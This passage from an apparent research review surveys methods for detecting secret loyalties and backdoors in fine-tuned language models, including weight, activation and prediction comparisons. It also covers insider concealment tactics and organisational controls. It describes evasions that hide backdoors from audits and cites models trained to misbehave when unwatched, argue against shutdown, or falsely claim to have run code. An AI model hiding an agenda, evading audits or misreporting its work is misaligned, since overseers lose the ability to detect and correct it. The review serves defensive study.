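A trigger phrase produces nearly the same pattern in the model every time, and ordinary users almost never type it. Training can link that pattern to one large change in the output that stands out from normal traffic. A broad loyalty, by contrast, might appear in a procurement report, a news summary or a piece of code. These contexts share no phrase, and each resembles many harmless conversations. If some of the conversations used to set the normal range already activated the loyalty, WeightWatch would treat its effects as normal.

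Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or to stop producing certain content, but they did not test a loyalty. In these models, WeightWatch had to detect a topic instead of a phrase. It flagged 91.0% of answers about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of answers involving harmful content in another, but only 36.2% in the third, which was trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.

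The researchers also used the method to explore three public models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, without knowing what they would find. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Qwen had far more directions related to emoji than the others. Given suitable prompts, it then used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

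OLMo's training data is public, so it can be used to check what such a search misses. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled examples concerned politics, but none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behavior much, so the omission isn't a clear failure of the method. Still, an auditor shouldn't expect every topic that makes up a noticeable part of the training data to appear among the largest weight changes. The search can also find only behavior that occurs somewhere in the conversations, so it would miss a loyalty that none of them activates.

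### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to read this trace. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and took the average:

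$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right]$$

Here h<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) is the activation at token j of text x<sub>n</sub>. Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, while a change present in all the texts remains. The researchers interpreted that change by translating it into the words it makes more likely, and by adding a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

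For a model trained on false claims about baking, the words included "culinary," and a joke about a barista and a physicist turned into text about cakes. For another model, which had learned to prefer cats from training data that contained only numbers, the trace produced words such as "cat" and "kitty."

To see how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what the fine-tuning was for. They tested 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice that caused emergent misalignment, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. Another model graded each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

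| Agent | Identified the broad aim | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL results, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With the ADL results, the agent was more than twice as good at naming the broad aim, even though it could ask only a tenth as many questions. It did not need an initial suspicion about the subject, which the black-box audits of secret loyalties lacked.

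Minder and colleagues also used the pretrained base model as the original model, so the difference included all of the assistant's post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about equally well. An auditor who lacks the version from just before the tampering might therefore still find a narrow agenda by comparing the model with an older version.

### How unrelated training data weakens the trace

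The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always expecting cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were a harmful side effect.

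Adding unrelated web text to the training data should stop the model from predicting cakes in every context, and it largely removed the trace. Even a small amount had a clear effect, and with more, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. A small Llama model lost the trace almost immediately, but its belief in the false facts also weakened. Two small models from the Qwen and Gemma families lost their traces more gradually and kept more of the false beliefs.

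This trade-off is useful for detection but unreliable. If an insider had to weaken the agenda to hide its trace, the defender would have either a trace to detect or a weaker agenda to face. But the Qwen and Gemma results suggest that hiding the trace can weaken the agenda only slightly. Diluting the training data also weakened Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty only somewhat. They did not apply ADL to those models, so these findings don't show that ADL would have missed the loyalty.

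An insider might not need to take extra steps to hide a trace. Developers normally post-train an assistant on many subjects at once, and Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after such broad training. If a hidden agenda formed a small part of the dataset, the other data would already dilute it. The absence of a trace is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose assistant has no hidden agenda, but somewhat better evidence for a model that had supposedly undergone one narrow fine-tuning run.

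A clear trace doesn't prove bad intent either. An honest company that trains a model on medical records should expect medical words in the trace. The auditor needs to compare the trace with the documented purpose of the training and look into anything that doesn't fit. For example, a politician's name in the trace of a model trained on customer support would justify examining the data again.

### Comparing the models' predictions

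Diluted training data may still affect words that a model is unlikely to choose. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect by comparing the raw scores that the model gives every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. For each position in a collection of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they are listed. A token such as "cake" can reach the top of the ranking if it is listed in many unrelated texts, even if it remains very unlikely in all of them.

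Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on small Qwen models that had learned the false facts about baking, varying the amount of unrelated text in the training data. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every amount tested, including when unrelated text made up most of the data, and an agent that used those words identified the training aim better. The comparison covered only one model family and one set of false facts.

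A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then to conceal them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that the scoring systems favor recipes with chocolate.

Different reference texts exposed different beliefs. Multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could use news reports, procurement documents and political speeches from several countries, which might reveal a loyalty that general web text does not activate. The researchers did not test the method on a secret loyalty.

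An auditor given only a list of words has to guess what connects them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a possible improvement. It uses a model that translates activations into ordinary language to describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's. The prompts never mention the hidden subject, so any correct description must come from the activations.

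### Evasions that defeat different methods

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models for the first time. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One brought up whales after a trigger phrase, and another criticized Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave as little trace as possible on ordinary prompts.

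Each method produced a ranked list of 72,558 words, and the researchers checked how high a word describing the hidden behavior ranked. For weights, they used the same directions as WeightWatch but translated them into words instead of using them to monitor conversations. They also tried an improved translation that accounts for how later layers transform each direction. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for the model with the trigger phrase.

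| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave little trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, simple translation | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, improved translation | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (ADL) | 131 | 13,983 |
| Predictions (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 |

ADL and Diff Mining found almost nothing in the second version, because both examine how the model handles ordinary text. The weight comparison was unaffected, and its improved version put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases across all the backdoors and their variants. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found evasions that hid the backdoor from weight comparisons but not from ADL or Diff Mining. No single method withstood both types of evasion, so a defender would do better to combine a weight comparison with ADL or Diff Mining.

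The Musk model is the closest of the five to a secret loyalty because it responds to a subject and expresses an attitude. Its score depends on words such as "reckless" and "broken," which the researchers chose because they knew what the model did. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice that these words are unusual and then work out whom they describe.

For each backdoor, the study included a control model trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. In most cases, the target words ranked high only for the backdoored model. The exception was a backdoor that switched off refusals. Words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high for that model, but also for its control, which had learned only to refuse. In the models trained with LoRA, they ranked just as high for the control. Refusal words in a weight difference therefore show that training affected refusals, but not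 that anyone tampered with them, because a developer who mixed in safety examples for good reasons could produce the same result.

### Testing how easily a model learns a suspected behavior

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model a little further and observe how easily it picks up a behavior that the auditor suspects. They reason that a model that already behaves this way in rare situations should need less training to do it openly.

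Ordinary fine-tuning is too powerful for this test, because it quickly teaches the behavior to any model. The researchers therefore update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters:

1. Collect a few hundred examples in which an assistant openly shows the suspected behavior. They don't need to include the situation that triggers it.
2. Train a copy of the suspect model on them for a fixed number of steps, updating only the fraction p.
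3. Have another model score how strongly the behavior appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Divide this score by the score after training all the parameters. The result, R<sub>p</sub> = e<sub>p</sub>/e<sub>100%</sub>, shows how much of the full effect the restricted training achieved.
5. Repeat the test on a similar model without the behavior, or on the same model with unrelated behaviors, and compare the results.

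If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behavior easily. Useful values were usually between 3% and 25%.

In a first experiment, the researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored obvious dangers to the user, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten black-box attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning only 5% of the parameters affected the misbehaving models more than the controls for all five behaviors.

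The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had deliberately trained. Other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training on 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the full effect for this behavior. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same researchers had looked for but not found.

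The AuditBench tests come closer to a realistic audit because other researchers built the models. Kane and colleagues considered 13 versions of Qwen3-14B and kept the seven that showed the hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. The method distinguished all seven from the original, most clearly when it trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters.

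The examples did not have to match the hidden behavior exactly. One of the seven models had the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers described earlier. When trained on examples that endorse everyday proposals despite evidence against them and never mention Anthropic, it still learned this behavior more readily than the original model did. An auditor who suspected favoritism might therefore find signs of it without knowing whom the model favored.

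Kane and colleagues never ran the test on the secret-loyalty model, which subtly favors Russian interests, because it was among the six that did not qualify. Models that flatter users or promote themselves did not qualify either. The screening kept the models with the strongest and most distinctive behavior, and a subtle agenda would presumably be harder to detect. The researchers did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior, and they did not compare it with other audit methods in a realistic setting.

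The auditor must also have a specific behavior in mind, because each candidate behavior needs its own examples and training runs. The method is therefore suited to following up on a lead from the data or from a model comparison. For example, if a Diff Mining word list contained a company's name, the auditor could use examples in which an assistant openly favors that company.

Safety-preserving training might complicate the comparison. Booster, for example, aims to make a model learn harmful behavior more slowly, so it could slow the learning that this test measures. Kane and colleagues did not examine this possibility. The comparison model should therefore have had the same safety-preserving training as the suspect.

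### Which checks depend on refusals or weaken with mixed data

| Check | Depends on refusals? | Effect of mixing in unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Partly | Makes harmful examples harder to find, though full summaries help |
| WeightWatch | No | Not measured directly |
| ADL | No | Largely removes the trace |
| Diff Mining | No | Weakens the trace, but less than for ADL |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | No | Not measured |

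The auditing agent depends on refusals because of its questions and test prompts, which a developer can change. Its access to the data does not depend on refusals. The other four methods measure something other than refusals, so a flat refusal rate does not in itself make them less informative.

The methods an insider might use to keep refusals flat could still interfere with ADL and Diff Mining. Mixing in safety examples and harmless conversations makes a narrow dataset more varied, which might weaken the trace that ADL detects. Minder and colleagues diluted their data with web text, so their results don't show how much a modest number of refusals would weaken the trace. A penalty that keeps a model close to its original on ordinary conversations could affect both methods, since they look for differences on ordinary text.

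Weight comparisons seem less vulnerable to mixing in ordinary examples. Most of the whale model's training examples were ordinary answers, and the improved weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. But that was a small model with a single short fine-tuning run. A large post-training run would make thousands of legitimate changes, which could displace the hidden agenda from the largest directions of weight change. The OLMo results suggest that some subjects never appear in those directions.

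A second check helps a defender less if the same evasion defeats both. Suppose two checks each detect 60% of tampered models. If their failures are independent, 16% of tampered models escape both. If they fail on the same models, 40% escape, and the second check adds nothing. ADL and Diff Mining are likely to fail together when a model shows no trace on ordinary text. Pairing either one with a weight comparison or an audit of the training data would help more than pairing them with each other.

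## How hard concealment would be for an insider

A defender needs an untouched earlier model, complete records and the freedom to investigate in order to compare weights or audit data. An insider may control some of these. The fourth premise of the masking argument is that an insider could apply safety-preserving methods without arousing suspicion. Whether that is true therefore depends on what the insider can access and who else is watching.

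### What each level of access allows

A customer of a fine-tuning service typically uploads a dataset and chooses a few settings, and the provider runs the training. The customer could mix in safety examples, but could add a penalty or freeze layers only if the provider allowed it. If the provider applied such methods to every job, the model's refusals would stay steady without the customer doing anything. The tampering would normally affect only the customer's version of the model.

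An employee who can add data to the developer's own post-training could affect every user. Banerjee and Aarne note that most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet. The employee doesn't design the training run but may not need to, because colleagues already include safety examples to teach the model to refuse.

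Someone who controls both the training run and its evaluations could use any of the methods and choose the refusal test. They would hardly need masking, since they could leave an awkward result out of the report. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers who train models have less authority, but their work attracts less attention.

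The table assumes a typical division of work, which will vary between companies.

| Method | Customer | Employee who can add data | Person who controls training and evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL penalty, projection or frozen layers | Only if the provider offers it | Only if the run already uses it | Yes |
| Hardening the model in advance | Only if the provider has done it | Only if colleagues have done it | Yes |
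| Choosing the refusal test | No | Usually not | Yes |

### Routine methods and quiet agendas

Researchers have published all these methods as ways to keep models safe. If a colleague asked why a training script contained a KL penalty or a thousand example refusals, the insider could truthfully answer that such measures prevent refusal drift. In a company that used these methods by default, leaving them out would look stranger than including them. The fourth premise therefore holds for anyone allowed to change the training setup, and for an employee whose colleagues have already added the methods. The insider would still have to hide the agenda, including its training data and any unrecorded training.

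Masking may also be unnecessary. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models barely differed from the originals on ordinary chats, although a KL penalty may have helped keep the difference small. Training a model to slant comparisons between suppliers does not directly train it to refuse less often.

In the earlier invented example, 5% of clean runs and 80% of tampered runs drifted, so seeing drift raised the chance of tampering from 1% to about 14%. If a quiet agenda caused drift in only 10% of tampered runs, seeing drift would raise the chance only to about 2%, and seeing no drift would lower it to 0.95%. Refusal drift would then be a poor signal even if nobody tried to mask it.

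This argument is weaker for agendas that involve harmful requests or rely on deceptive training examples, because those could change refusals more. A broad loyalty might also generalize further than the insider intended. A model trained to favor one government might start to favor authoritarian governments in general, which ordinary tests of political bias could reveal. Emergent misalignment is a precedent for such spillover. Lamerton and Roger saw little spillover in their narrow models, but it is unclear whether anyone could train a much broader loyalty with as little.

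### Advantages for defenders

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty gives defenders a starting point that emergent misalignment does not, because it serves a specific principal. An auditor can list the people, companies and governments with the means and motive to tamper with a model, then test how the model treats each one.

A longer list of names produces more false leads. Suppose the test wrongly implicates an innocent name 1% of the time. With 25 names, an audit of a clean model would produce at least one false lead about 22% of the time, if the errors were independent. A list of 2,000 names, which might include every employee with access to training, would produce about 20 false leads. Experiments also only partly support this approach, since knowing the politician's name alone helped Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques only slightly.

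Defenders can also rehearse an attack by building their own tampered models and studying the traces that tampering leaves. This advantage has the most evidence, since much of the research on auditing works this way. But the AuditBench results and the evasions found by Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that a defender who has studied one method of tampering may not recognize the results of another.

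Catching an insider can stop that person from trying again, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run for the same reasons. How much the prospect of being caught deters insiders depends on whether investigators can identify the culprit and what happens to that person afterward. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders to face prosecution, but they know of no case that has tested the main US computer-crime law against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit a replacement for an insider who is caught.

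Two other advantages rest mainly on reasoning. The first is that models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so a government could use them to check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. This would fail if one actor had compromised several companies, or if one company's models were so far ahead that no others could check them. A slight bias might also be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between untampered models. The second is that an insider who used AI agents to do the tampering would have to instruct them, probably in plain language that the company could log. But small research teams can already build narrow loyalties into models, so an insider might not need much help from agents.

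### Where current defenses fall short

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, distinguishes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company audits its trained models, prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model with another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data. Plan B omits the data records. Plan C includes only the audits, and Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at this level.

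Under Plan C, the model that passed the audit might not be the one people are using. In that case, a flat refusal rate would not be evidence about the model in use, however carefully someone measured it. Forethought expects that even Plan B will eventually be insufficient. It thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI could speed up the engineering work.

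Forethought also thought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger found evidence against this, at least for a narrow loyalty. Both could be right if Forethought meant a loyalty that was active in far more conversations.

Forethought proposes contests between a team that tampers with models and a team that tries to detect the tampering, to find out which protections matter. The organizers would hold the defenders' methods fixed and give the attackers more access until they succeeded, then let the defenders respond. Such contests could show whether defenders can win without complete data records, and whether a company should keep details of its audits from the staff who train its models.

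Recent events at OpenAI suggest that controls on insiders are still immature. The company disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw a need for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The case concerns secrecy, so it is only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI protects its training runs.

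### Records of who changed which data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite undetected, logs of every edit and filter applied to the data, and regular checks of each file's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. With these records, investigators would be able to find data that someone added or altered outside the normal process, and would know whom to question.

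Records can't show that an approved example is harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. A log administrator could also falsify the records, so a separate team should control them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. The company plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and concerning behavior by both human and AI insiders. Achieving this would give Anthropic much of what Plan A requires, provided the records cover all training data and insiders can't alter them.

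Anthropic no longer routinely runs another check, which reviewed a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. The company says the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun also flagged nothing. These results are weak evidence about hidden agendas, because the check looked for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect. Sampling can also miss rare examples. If a dataset contained 100 poisoned examples, a random 1% sample would miss all of them 37% of the time.

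Existing checks catch some honest mistakes. Webull reports that Claude Mythos 5 learned some undesirable behaviors it was only supposed to learn to flag, because of a bug in the training data, and that Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. An insider would try to make poisoned data harder to notice than an accidental error.

Records also need to cover outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks. The contractors are not known to have altered any training data, but post-training uses human feedback, so the platforms that collect it are a possible route for tampering.

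### Review by a second person

A company can require two authorized people to approve any model deployment and any change to a dataset or data filter. An insider acting alone would then have to deceive a reviewer or recruit an accomplice. The rule would catch unexplained changes and crude poisoning, but not data that looks innocent to a careful reader. It also offers little protection against an executive who can overrule the reviewer or choose someone compliant.

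Human review is becoming rarer as AI agents do more of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. By this estimate, people review at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. The figures don't show how often a second person checks changes to training data, and those changes could receive much closer attention. The paper also quotes a company's admission that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

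If the second reviewer is an AI model, it is independent only if the insider can't influence its training. An insider who can tamper with both the main model and the monitor could train the monitor to ignore the evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 study of when a backdoor planted in a safety classifier through its fine-tuning data can escape black-box testing. Developers therefore need to protect a monitor's training data as carefully as the main model's.

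### Reproducible training runs

If training were fully reproducible, an auditor could rerun it from the recorded data, code and random seeds and get exactly the same weights. A mismatch would reveal that someone had used unrecorded data, added a secret stage of training or edited the weights directly.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that current training isn't deterministic, so even an honest rerun produces somewhat different weights. The earlier comparison of random seeds showed that the models' behavior can differ noticeably too. An approximate rerun might therefore expose a major unrecorded change but not a narrow agenda. Saving the weights, gradients and data for every training step would help auditors find where two runs diverged, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

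An auditor could reduce the computation needed by repeating only randomly chosen stretches of training between saved versions. If someone had tampered with one of 100 stretches, repeating ten would find it 10% of the time, assuming training could be reproduced exactly. But even a perfect rerun would not reveal poisoned examples in the approved data, because both runs would use them. An insider who controlled the records and the rerun could also make them match.

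Checking a finished model is simpler because its weights no longer change. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its deployed models come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began cryptographically signing all internal traffic carrying model inputs and outputs, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. A mature version would address the risk that someone replaces an approved model with another, but it would not help if the approved model already had a hidden agenda.

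### Evaluations by a separate team

A separate team can write refusal prompts that nobody used in training, obtain the model from the deployment system instead of from the people who trained it, and keep the details of its audits from those people. This would make it harder for someone in charge of training to manipulate the results, but it would not stop company leaders who decide what the evaluators may see or publish.

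In a February 2026 statement quoted by NDTV, Anthropic said it expected narrow bad behaviors produced by intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Both statements can be true, since an attack may be unlikely even if it would be hard to detect.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They gave a second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning but did not independently search for tampering. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and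 they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information.

Even a well-placed team can miss serious problems that nobody is trying to hide. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of severe misalignment that it later found in its models. An evaluation may also come too late. Under goals that Anthropic set in July 2026, now archived in its *Previous goals*, a senior official could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete. A secretly loyal model could then help write code or prepare training data for its successor while evaluators were still testing it.
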